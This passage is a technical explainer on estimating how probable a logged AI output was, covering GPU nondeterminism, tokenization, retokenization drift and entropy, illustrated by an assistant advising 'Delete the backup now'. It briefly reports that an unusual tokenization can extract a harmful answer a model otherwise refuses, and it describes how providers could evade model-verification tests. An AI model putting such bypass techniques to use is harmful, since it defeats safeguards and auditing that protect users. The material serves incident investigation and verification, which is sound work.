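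A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and the order of addition can depend on what else the server is doing. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, may divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason the same request gives different results at different times. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should give the same reply every time. It got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that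 add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version of those kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Reasoning models can diverge even more. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With greedy decoding in BF16, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 percent and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

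These results overstate the problem for scoring. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the logits can switch the greedy choice, and from then on the model continues a different text. Teacher forcing keeps the text fixed. If a token has a probability of 0.501 in one run and 0.499 in another, its log-probability changes by 0.004, and the next logged token is still scored given the same preceding text.

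A study of token probabilities is therefore more useful here than one of generated text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times, in batches of 2 to 16 with other randomly chosen questions. They used four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of accelerator, and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90 percent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percentage points. The variation was similar across models and accelerators and grew with batch size. It was largest for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1.

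That last finding sounds reassuring for an investigator, since the suspicious token in an incident often has a low probability. But the score uses logarithms, and there the pattern is different. Fu and colleagues also looked at the logits and found about the same amount of noise at every probability. If a token's logit rises by a small amount $\epsilon$ and the others stay the same, its probability rises by about $p(1-p)\epsilon$, but its log-probability rises by about $(1-p)\epsilon$. Here is the effect of an increase of 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration:

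| Original probability | New probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9523 | 0.0023 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.5125 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 0.0210 | 0.0010 | 0.049 |

So the noise barely changes the absolute probability of an unlikely token, but it changes that token's contribution to the score the most. In the last row, the probability still changes by only 5 percent of its original value.

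### Different software, precision and routing

Larger differences can arise when the investigator uses different software from the operator. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where developers generate text with a fast inference engine and then recompute its token probabilities with separate training software. Recomputing them is the same calculation as scoring a log. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen2.5-32B with identical weights in vLLM, a popular inference engine, and FSDP, a training system. Some token probabilities differed greatly, and in the most extreme cases a token had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

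Yao and colleagues also found that the version of vLLM they used did not directly return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from, so they had to modify it. An operator who saved log-probabilities at the time of an incident may therefore not have saved the ones used for sampling.

Contradictions that extreme are rare. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the error at each token as the difference between the two log-probabilities:

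$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{recomputed}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)$$

In training runs with a small Qwen3 model, the average size of $\delta_t$ was small, but the largest values came close to 1.0, which is enough to multiply or divide a probability by about 2.7. The paper also traces one sentence that Qwen3-8B produced by greedy decoding, beginning "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two systems agreed closely on most of the tokens, but at the position of "that", the training software assigned a probability of 0.56 to a colon and a line break instead.

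In the backup example, an error of 1.0 in either direction would put the raw probability of "Delete" between 0.007 and 0.054. Every value in that range is far above one in 100,000, so the investigator could still rule out an extremely rare accident.

Numerical precision can also make the recomputed probability differ from the sampling probability. Quantization means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16, to save memory and time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that some developers deliberately accept a larger mismatch by generating text with quantized models. An investigator who has only the full-precision weights would then score the log with a slightly different model from the one that generated it.

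Mixture-of-experts models add another source of mismatch, because a routing step sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference between generation and recomputation can send a token to a different expert and change the result abruptly. In some systems each expert also has limited capacity, so the routing depends on the other requests in the batch. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes recording the experts used during generation and replaying those choices during the recomputation. An operator could log the same information for an investigator.

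Matching kernels can remove the numerical differences completely. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports bitwise identical probabilities from vLLM and FSDP with matching kernels in both, for Qwen3-8B on a single type of GPU. Different GPU types round differently, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* proposes kernels that give identical results across them. However, installing such kernels after an incident makes only the new calculation repeatable. If the operator generated the output with ordinary kernels under an unknown load, nobody can recover its exact original probability unless the software saved it at the time.

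### How small errors add up over a long output

The error in the total score is the sum of the per-token errors $\delta_t$. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. But they are slightly negative on average, because the software sampled the tokens from the original distribution, and tokens sampled from one distribution have a lower average log-probability under any other. The average drop per token is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

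Thinking Machines Lab measured a KL divergence of around 0.001, with occasional spikes, between the sampling and training software in one of its experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model. Reading this as an average per token gives a rough idea of the total error. For small errors, the variance of $\delta_t$ is about twice the KL divergence, so its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{0.002}$, or 0.045 nats. If the errors at different tokens are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the length, whereas the bias grows in proportion to the length:

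| Tokens in the output | Average shift in the score (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.005 | 0.10 |
| 100 | −0.1 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | −1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | −10 | 4.5 |

For "Delete the backup now", an error of one standard deviation would change one in 195 to one in 176 or one in 216. For a 1,000-token output, it would change the probability by a factor of four, on top of an average drop by a factor of 2.7, so stating that probability to three significant figures would be misleading. The log score changes much less in relative terms. At Llama 3.1 8B's average surprisal of about 0.5 nats per token, a 1,000-token output would score about −500, and an error of 2 nats would be less than half a percent of that.

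These are estimates from a single experiment, and occasional values of $\delta_t$ near 1.0 make large errors more common than they would be under a bell curve. An investigator can measure the spread directly by scoring the same log several times, alone and in batches of different sizes, and if possible on different GPUs. Repeated scoring won't detect a bias that all the runs share, such as from using the wrong version of the weights.

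### Checking which model and settings produced the output

All of this assumes that the investigator has the right model and roughly the right settings. Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to test that assumption despite numerical noise, using the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Many inference engines draw a token by adding a random number $g_v$ to each logit and taking the highest total:

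$$\text{token drawn} = \arg\max_{v} \,(y_v + T g_v)$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is selected with exactly its softmax probability. Anyone who knows the seed and the sampling code can regenerate the same numbers, which makes the draw almost deterministic. If the model and settings are right, the recomputed token should nearly always match the logged one.

In the backup example at temperature 1 without truncation, the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as logits: −0.36 for "Keep", −1.27 for "Check" and −3.91 for "Delete". Suppose the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1, −0.3 and 4.0. The totals are −0.26, −1.57 and 0.09, so "Delete" is chosen because of an unlucky, unusually high random number, and the log fits the claimed setup. If the seed instead gave "Delete" a random number of 0.5, its total would be −3.41, which is 3.15 below the total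 for "Keep". That gap is too large for ordinary noise, so the investigator would have to question the log, the seed, the settings or the model.

Karvonen and colleagues use this gap, capped and averaged over many tokens, as their test score. With the right model and settings, over 98 percent of tokens typically matched exactly. The method could distinguish 4-bit from 16-bit weights almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took more text to detect. For example, storing only the model's cached intermediate results in 8 bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

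The test is weaker when the investigator doesn't know which hardware the operator used and has to allow for several possibilities. In that case, the averaged gap could not reliably distinguish temperature 1.1 from 1.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, even with 10,000 tokens. Average surprisal could, and so could a version of the test that gave more weight to rare large gaps. When the hardware and software matched, a few thousand tokens were enough for the original test.

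A five-token reply is too short to test this way. The investigator could instead test other outputs that the same deployment produced around the same time, if the operator kept their seeds. A long agent transcript may contain enough text on its own.

When the seed is unavailable, Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing the average surprisal with what the claimed model and settings normally give. For some changes, including quantization, this needs about five to ten times as much text as the seed-based test. It is also easier to evade. They showed that a provider could run a quantized model and adjust the temperature until the average surprisal matched, but the seed-based test still detected the change.

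They also tested compressed records of the model's internal activations, which the provider has to save during generation. These records can reveal the use of 4-bit weights within two tokens. But a record shows only that the claimed model would compute those activations when given the logged text. A dishonest operator could invent a harmless output, run it through the real model and save valid activations, so the method can't prove that the model wrote the logged text.

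Exact replay is possible if the operator plans for it. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that fixes the seed and decoding settings and runs under tightly controlled conditions. Two machines with the same type of GPU processed 1,000 prompts, and the logits and tokens matched exactly across 10,000 runs. Between two different types of GPU, the logits differed by about $10^{-7}$. With an incident log from such a system, an investigator could repeat the original run instead of estimating how close the recomputation came.

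### Who can do the calculation

The developer is in the best position to determine the sampling probability, since it has the weights and, if it hosts the model, the serving software and records of the settings. It can also save each token's log-probability as the software samples it, which avoids most of the numerical problems. But it has to start saving these before an incident. It also has to keep the model usable, which OpenAI did not do after the Hugging Face incident.

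Anyone with enough hardware can compute a raw score with an open-weight model, but the sampling probability still depends on information from whoever ran the model. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B over the internet in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit reference version, and SiliconFlow's fitted the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, and for two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, much of the difference probably came from an older chat template and system prompt. So an investigator who downloads the published weights and the current template may be scoring a different setup from the one that produced the log.

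An investigator without the weights depends on the provider's API. Many APIs can report log-probabilities for text the model has just generated, but scoring a log requires them for text the investigator supplies, which is a separate feature. Providers change these options, so it is best to test the exact model and API by sending a short known text and checking whether the response contains a value for every supplied token.

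If it doesn't, the outsider may be able to use a slower method, because some APIs list the few most likely next tokens at each step with their log-probabilities. The outsider can send the context, look for the first logged token in the list, add that token to the input, and repeat. "Delete" was the third choice in the example, so it would appear in a list of five. A less likely token might not appear, and then the outsider learns only that its probability was no higher than the lowest one in the list. This method takes one request per token and needs an API that will continue a partly written reply. The outsider should also check whether the values are raw or adjusted. If none of this is possible, the outsider can still generate many replies and count how often the logged one appears.

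An outsider also can't be sure of reaching the same model. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, recorded the full model name and system prompt for every request to an Anthropic model, but notes that a provider may change the weights behind a name. The outsider's own computer can also affect the result. In an early run, the command-line program picked up local settings, and two honest attempts to reproduce one answer gave very different results until Alimoğlu fixed the prompt.

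Token IDs can be missing too. According to Microsoft's *Serving LLMs under Agent-lightning*, OpenAI's public API reports log-probabilities but not token IDs, while vLLM has been able to return the IDs since version 0.10.2. Without the IDs, the outsider has to split the logged text into tokens again, and NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* warns that this can produce a different token sequence with different log-probabilities.

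## Does the same text have more than one score?

A text has a separate score for every token sequence that spells it. For ordinary English, retokenizing a logged text usually gives the same tokens the model generated during the incident. When it doesn't, splitting a single rare word differently can change the computed probability by a factor of thousands.

### The canonical tokenization

Most current language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE), described in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It adds the merge to a list of rules and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and keeps applying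 the highest-priority rule that fits, until none does. The same text therefore always gives the same token sequence, called its canonical tokenization.

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy vocabulary of six tokens: "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". If the merge rules are, in order, a+b, c+a and c+ab, the tokenizer splits "cab" into c, a and b, merges a and b into ab, and then merges c and ab into the single token "cab". But the vocabulary can also spell the word as c+a+b, ca+b or c+ab.

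In real vocabularies, the number of spellings grows exponentially with the length of the text. Geh and colleagues count 52 spellings of "Tokens" with the Llama 2 tokenizer, of which Tok+ens is the canonical one, and more than $10^{267}$ spellings of their paper's abstract. The canonical spelling isn't always the one a reader would expect. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Thing" as T+hing, although its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing". They also give a simple test: a token sequence is canonical if decoding it to text and encoding that text again returns the same tokens.

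A model is usually trained only on canonical sequences. It still gives the others some probability, so the software sometimes samples one. The user can't tell, since the text on the screen is identical.

### The probability of the text itself

The marginal string probability is the probability of a text $x$ summed over every token sequence $v$ that spells it:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_{v \text{ spells } x} p(v \mid c)$$

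No term in the sum is negative, so for any one sequence $v'$ that spells $x$,

$$p(x \mid c) = p(v' \mid c) + \sum_{v \neq v'} p(v \mid c) \;\geq\; p(v' \mid c)$$

The probability of a single tokenization is a lower bound on the probability of the text. With the right model and context, scoring only the canonical tokenization can therefore underestimate the text's probability but can't overestimate it.

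In the backup example, the token "Delete" had a probability of 0.02. Suppose the model could also have written the word as two tokens, "De" with a probability of 0.001, followed by "lete" with a probability of 0.5. This adds 0.0005 to the word's probability, for a total of 0.0205. If the probabilities of the other four tokens stay the same, the probability of the whole reply rises from one in 195 to one in 190.

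For longer texts, nobody can add up all the terms. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the exact marginal is #P-hard, and that even finding the most likely tokenization is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for every case of it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems, where no one has found any. #P-hard is the counterpart for counting or summing problems, and is at least as difficult.

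The proof turns a logic puzzle, which is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, into a string. For each variable, the string contains "abc", which can be tokenized as a+bc (true) or ab+c (false). The string then has one "d" for each condition, and the model gives that "d" a high probability only if the earlier choices satisfy the condition. Finding the most likely tokenization would therefore solve the puzzle. This is hard because a token's probability can depend on how all the text before it was tokenized. If it depended only on the previous token, the most likely tokenization would be easy to find.

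These results describe the worst case, for a model that could have any probabilities. On real text, Geh and colleagues found that the canonical sequence usually has nearly all the probability. They searched for a more likely sequence, abandoning any partial sequence whose probability had already fallen below that of the canonical one. On a test sentence that they lengthened word by word, the search always returned the canonical sequence, although it reached its one-hour limit as the text grew.

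They also found exceptions:

| Text | Canonical tokenization | Share of the text's probability | Likelier tokenization | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tongueless" | tong+uel+ess | 0.474 | tongue+less | 0.518 |
| "Hypnopaturist" | Hyp+nop+atu+rist | 0.0004 | Hyp+no+patu+rist | 0.9948 |

The canonical score of "tongueless" is 0.75 nats below the score of the text, a factor of about two in probability. For "Hypnopaturist", an invented word, the gap is 7.8 nats, a factor of 2,500.

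### Estimating the sum

Geh and colleagues estimate the marginal by importance sampling, which means drawing terms of a sum at random and weighting each one to correct for how often the procedure draws it. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the context and keep only the next tokens that match the beginning of the text.
2. Rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draw one.
3. Move past the characters that the token covers, and repeat until the text is complete.
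4. Multiply the rescaled probabilities to get $q(v)$, the chance that this procedure produces the sequence. Multiply the original probabilities to get $p(v \mid c)$.
5. Divide the second product by the first, repeat the whole procedure $N$ times, and average the results.

$$p(x \mid c) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(v^{(i)} \mid c)}{q(v^{(i)})}$$

Dividing by $q(v)$ makes the expected value of the average equal the sum. A sequence $v$ is sampled with probability $q(v)$ and contributes $p(v \mid c)/q(v)$ each time, so its expected contribution per sample is $p(v \mid c)$, which is its term in the sum.

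For "Delete" with the two spellings above, the matching first tokens have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001, which add up to 0.021. The procedure draws "Delete" with probability 0.952, and the ratio is 0.02/0.952 = 0.021. It draws "De" with probability 0.048, after which "lete" is the only token that fits, and the ratio is 0.0005/0.048, or about 0.0105. The expected ratio is 0.952 × 0.021 + 0.048 × 0.0105 = 0.0205, which is the correct total.

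The procedure looks only one token ahead, so it can start on a tokenization that becomes very unlikely under the model a few characters later. In the tests by Geh and colleagues, the estimates that were far from the canonical probability came from samples that didn't include the canonical sequence. An investigator can avoid this by scoring the canonical sequence separately and adding the probabilities of any other distinct sequences found by sampling. That sum counts each sequence at most once, so it is always a lower bound on the text's total probability, and a better one than the canonical probability alone. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, did something similar with the tokenizer's highest-ranked sequences, and it performed well compared with random sampling.

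Chirkova and colleagues sample the tokenization in larger pieces, dividing the text into blocks of roughly one word each. For each block, they score up to 128 tokenizations given the tokens already chosen, and pick one in proportion to its probability. Each choice takes more of the upcoming text into account, but the method needs many model evaluations per block and has to process the blocks in order, while teacher forcing needs only one pass.

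### How large is the gap for a long output?

Chirkova and colleagues compared the two scores on 800-token sequences, using GPT-2 and the 1.7-billion-parameter multilingual model BLOOM. Using the marginal improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5 percent in most cases. For GPT-2, the gap was 0.45 percent on Wikipedia, 1.56 percent on Twitter posts and 1.99 percent on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, it was 0.10 percent on French, 0.56 percent on Python code, 0.98 percent on C++ and 1.31 percent on Basque.

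Long, rare words seem to cause much of the gap. For 90 percent of the blocks in the Wikipedia text, the sampling procedure chose the canonical tokenization with probability above 0.999. For 0.7 percent of the blocks, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", the probability was below 0.5.

A percentage of the log-likelihood becomes a number of nats when multiplied by the total surprisal. The factor in brackets is how many times more likely the text is than its canonical tokenization:

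| Total surprisal of the output | Gap of 0.1% | Gap of 0.5% | Gap of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.27 nats ("Delete the backup now") | 0.005 nats (1.005) | 0.03 nats (1.03) | 0.11 nats (1.11) |
| 500 nats | 0.5 nats (1.6) | 2.5 nats (12) | 10 nats (22,000) |
| 3,000 nats | 3 nats (20) | 15 nats (3 million) | 60 nats ($10^{26}$) |

A total of 500 nats is typical for 1,000 tokens that a model such as Llama 3.1 8B generated itself, while 3,000 nats is closer to GPT-2's total for 1,000 tokens of Wikipedia. The percentages come from human-written text and two old, small models, so they are only a rough guide to the gap for a current model's own output.

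The table also explains why Geh and colleagues say that the marginal is practically the same as the canonical probability, whereas Chirkova and colleagues found a gap in almost every sequence. Geh and colleagues mostly tested short answers to exam-style questions, and a gap too small to notice over ten words can reach several nats over 800 tokens.

Cao and Rimell report gaps of up to 1.9 percent in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal per word. Their largest gap was on abstracts of scientific papers, where the perplexity was 179, or 5.19 nats per word. A 1.9 percent fall in perplexity equals a fall of 0.019 nats per word, which is under 0.4 percent of the log-likelihood and in line with the other results.

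For a 500-nat output, ignoring the other tokenizations typically shifts the score by about as much as numerical noise does. That is usually acceptable when reporting the log score, but an investigator who converts it to a "one in N" probability should say that the figure is for one tokenization.

### When the log keeps only text

Another problem occurs when the investigator scores different tokens from the ones the model produced. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that generates the word "HAVING" as H+AVING. The software decodes the tokens and logs the text. When someone encodes that text later, the tokenizer returns HAV+ING, so the scoring program looks up the probabilities of two tokens that the model never generated.

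Engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning call this retokenization drift. It makes their software train on the wrong tokens. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, defines it as the failure to get the original token sequence back after decoding it to text and encoding that text again.

Drift can make the recomputed probability too high or too low. If the model wrote De+lete and the investigator scores "Delete", the probability for that word comes out as 0.02 instead of 0.0005. If the model wrote "Hypnopaturist" in its most likely tokenization, scoring the canonical one makes the word look 2,500 times less likely than the sequence the software sampled, which adds 7.8 nats of surprisal. An investigator might attribute that surprisal to odd model behavior when it came from the tokenizer. With truncation, the recomputed probability is zero if the canonical sequence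 contains a token below the cutoff, even though the settings, the model and the text are all correct.

*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often drift occurs. Dong and Qin generated 2,048 completions from each of four open models in three settings (three-digit addition, and school mathematics problems with and without a chat template), then decoded and re-encoded them all. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, 4.1 and 5.2 percent of completions changed in the two school mathematics settings. In every other combination of model and setting, at most 0.39 percent changed. No more than 0.08 percent of the tokens differed in any combination.

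Re-encoding a short English answer is therefore very likely to produce the same tokens. But at a rate of 0.08 percent, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would contain about eight affected tokens. An agent's transcript also contains more of the text that causes drift than a mathematics answer does.

### Where drift is likeliest

Geh and colleagues let models generate text without a prompt and found that longer outputs were more often non-canonical. Most of the non-canonical outputs were not in English, and many consisted of code or used unusual characters. Chirkova and colleagues' results on Wikipedia text add rare and complex words to these categories. Product names, usernames and file paths, which are common in incident logs, probably belong with them.

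Moving the boundary between the prompt and the reply can also change the score. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the" and found a probability of 0.98 for " one", the next word of the proverb. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to $5 \times 10^{-7}$. In GPT-2's training data, the space is nearly always part of the following word's token, so a separate space followed by "one" hardly ever occurs. An investigator who puts the boundary one character too far to the right would therefore conclude that an almost certain word was extremely unlikely.

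The opposite mistake is to encode the context and the output as one text. The tokenizer may then merge the last character of the context with the first character of the output. Dong and Qin found that in mathematics solutions where a calculator inserts its results, encoding everything together changed the tokens at 19 of 8,564 boundaries. Each time, the tokenizer had joined the model's "=" to a decimal point or minus sign at the start of the calculator's result. It is safer to encode each piece separately and join the lists of token IDs. In a chat format, the control symbols between turns prevent most such merges.

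Tool calls cause the most trouble, because the log may not contain the text the model wrote. Many systems parse a tool call into a structured object, store that, and write it out again when they need text. According to the vLLM post, this can alter the spacing, and some parsers correct errors in the call. Writing the call out again did not reproduce the original text in any of the nine cases that Dong and Qin constructed. Reapplying a chat template preserved the text in only two of six cases. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen's template can remove an earlier marker that opened the model's reasoning.

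An agent's harmful act is usually a tool call, so an exact record matters most for tool calls. Summing over tokenizations doesn't correct for altered text in the log, because every tokenization in the sum spells the altered text.

### Saving the token IDs

The operator can avoid all of these problems by saving the token IDs when the software draws them. In vLLM, setting `return_token_ids` to true in a request adds two lists to the response: `prompt_token_ids`, the exact input after the chat template, and `token_ids`, the output. A token ID fits in four bytes, so a transcript of a million tokens needs about four megabytes.

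Developers who train agents already work this way. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes "Token-In-Token-Out", which requires the trainer to evaluate the exact sequence that the inference engine received and produced. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that attaches the input token IDs, output token IDs and log-probabilities to each message as the model generates it. An investigator who had those three fields in an incident log would have nearly everything needed for scoring.

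Scoring a logged reply requires the exact input IDs as well as the output IDs. An agent's software normally sends the conversation back to the model as text before each new step, and the server encodes it again. Suppose a model writes "having" as h+aving in its first reply. In the prompt for the second reply, the same word may appear as hav+ing. The model produced the second reply after the re-encoded version, so, as He and colleagues point out, anyone who puts the original tokens back into the history changes the prompt. The investigator therefore needs h+aving to score the first reply and hav+ing in the context to score the second. Saving the input and output IDs for every call preserves both versions, whereas a single continuous transcript of everything the model generated omits the re-encoded one.

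Outside investigators often can't get the IDs. *Polar* (2026), which describes another training system, notes that providers' interfaces may return text, structured tool calls or separate reasoning fields instead of the exact tokens. Investigators can still partly check for drift if the log recorded each reply's token count, as billing records often do. If re-encoding the text gives a different count, either drift has occurred or the text is incomplete. In Dong and Qin's audit, 209 of the 274 stretches of text whose tokens changed also changed in token count, nearly all because the tokenizer merged pieces that the model had written separately. In the other 65, only a token boundary moved, as in the "HAVING" example, so a count would miss them.

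### The recorded tokens or the text the user saw?

The probability of a text includes every token sequence that produces it, so it can be much higher than the probability of the recorded sequence. Suppose the saved IDs show that the model wrote the backup reply as De+lete, followed by the usual four tokens. That sequence has a probability of about one in 7,800. The text "Delete the backup now" has a probability of one in 190, because nearly all replies with that text would use the ordinary token for "Delete".

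An administrator who wants to know how often the assistant would give this advice needs the second figure. The user read a sentence, and the way the model divided it into tokens made no difference to the harm. Reporting one in 7,800 would make the reply look 40 times rarer than it was. (Even one in 190 leaves out the same advice in other words.)

The first figure is the right one for checking the record. If the operator saved log-probabilities during the incident, the investigator has to compare them with recomputed values for the same tokens. The seed-based test of Karvonen and colleagues, which regenerates the random draws, also needs the exact tokens. The investigator also needs them to find where the software drew an unlikely token, which in this example is "De", drawn at a probability of 0.001.

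When the log has only text, the investigator can compute the canonical score and describe it as a lower bound on the probability of that text. The score is not a bound on the probability of the token sequence that the software drew, which may have been more or less likely than the canonical one. This distinction hardly matters for a short reply in plain English, but the sampling estimate is worth running for an output with rare names or code, at least on the words where the canonical tokenization looks strange.

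### When the tokens of the context are different

Drift in the conversation history changes the context of everything that follows. Several studies have tested models on unusually tokenized input, with moderately reassuring results for English. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly split the prompts of 20 benchmarks into smaller tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7 percent and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1 percent. The models still replied in correctly tokenized text. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, did much worse on prompts split into single characters and produced misspellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the odd tokens as spelling mistakes, but that base models imitate them.

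This robustness is weaker in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports a similar test in 27 languages. Performance fell by an average of 23.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. It fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces.

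These experiments changed tokens throughout the prompt, far more than drift would. But they measured whether the answers were still correct, and a model can answer correctly in both cases while the probability of a particular reply changes a lot. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) had OLMo-2 7B answer the same prompts under different tokenizations, always taking the most probable token. The replies varied, and the model solved some programming problems only when the prompt was tokenized non-canonically. They also found that the model's internal representations of the different versions grew more similar during training but did not become identical.

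Cao and Rimell found that a word is much less probable the second time it appears in a document if it is tokenized differently from the first time. Suppose an agent reads a file name in a tool result and then writes it in a deletion command. If the investigator re-encodes only one of the two occurrences, the copied name may look like an unlikely choice.

The worst case is an attack that depends on the tokenization. Dong and Qin report from earlier research that an unusual tokenization of a dangerous request can get an answer from a model that refuses the same request in its canonical tokenization. The attacker has to submit token IDs directly, which a text-only service does not allow. If the log contains only text, the investigator will re-encode the request in its canonical tokenization, and the model will give the harmful reply a very low probability. The reply would then look extremely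 unlikely, although it may have been likely after the tokens that the attacker sent.

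## Why does every long output get a tiny probability?

A long output gets a tiny probability because the calculation multiplies together one probability per token, and each is below 1. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a 50-token suffix in which every token has a probability of 0.9. The whole suffix has a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. For 100 such tokens, the probability is about 0.000027, or one in 38,000.

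At an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token, roughly what Karvonen and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a 300-token reply has a total surprisal of 150 nats. Its probability is $e^{-150}$, or about $10^{-65}$. This would be as true of a 300-token soup recipe as of a harmful reply from the same model. An investigator's report that the model had a one in $10^{65}$ chance of producing the harmful text would therefore be accurate, but the figure would not measure harm. The main exceptions are texts that the model has memorized or can copy from its context, where nearly every token has a probability close to 1.

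### Entropy

The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, and a model can word a long reply in so many ways that each wording gets a minute share. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. For a single token it is the average surprisal of a token drawn from the distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

In the backup example, the first token had a 0.70 probability of being "Keep", 0.28 of being "Check" and 0.02 of being "Delete". Its entropy, or expected surprisal, is 0.70 × 0.357 + 0.28 × 1.273 + 0.02 × 3.912 = 0.68 nats. Each further token adds its own entropy, so the expected surprisal of an output grows with its length.

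We can read the exponential of the average entropy per token as the number of equally likely choices the model has at each step, which Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) call the branching factor in *LLM Probability Concentration*. An average of 0.5 nats gives 1.65 choices per token, so there are $1.65^{300}$, or about $10^{65}$, possible 300-token replies.

Yang and colleagues measured branching factors for several open-weight models. The table converts some of their results into the probability of a typical 300-token output. The settings differed between tasks, so the figures show only the general range.

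| Model and task | Choices per token | Entropy per token (nats) | Probability of a typical 300-token output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, science and mathematics exam questions | 1.28 | 0.25 | $10^{-32}$ |
| The 0.5-nat example above | 1.65 | 0.50 | $10^{-65}$ |
| A chat-tuned model, creative stories | 2.17 | 0.77 | $10^{-101}$ |
| The same model before chat tuning, creative stories | 4.05 | 1.40 | $10^{-182}$ |

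A typical story is therefore about $10^{69}$ times less probable than a typical exam answer of the same length, simply because there are more ways to write a story.

### Typical outputs

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) illustrates what a typical output looks like with a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about one in 38,000. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable. But there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13 percent. The number of tails is between 5 and 15 about 94 percent of the time.

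Almost every run of tosses is therefore one of a huge number of sequences that are each very improbable and have similar probabilities. Information theorists call these sequences typical. By the asymptotic equipartition property, the surprisal of a long run of $n$ tosses, divided by $n$, is very likely to be close to $H$, the entropy of one toss in bits. As *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) explains, there are roughly $2^{nH}$ typical sequences, and together they have nearly all the probability. For 100 tosses of this coin, that is about $10^{14}$ sequences out of $10^{30}$.

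### What has been shown for language models

The coin's tosses are independent and all have the same probabilities, whereas each token of a reply depends on everything before it. The textbook versions of the theorem therefore don't cover language models. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version that does. It compares an output's average surprisal with the average entropy of the distributions from which its own tokens came. As the length $n$ grows, the difference between them very probably becomes small:

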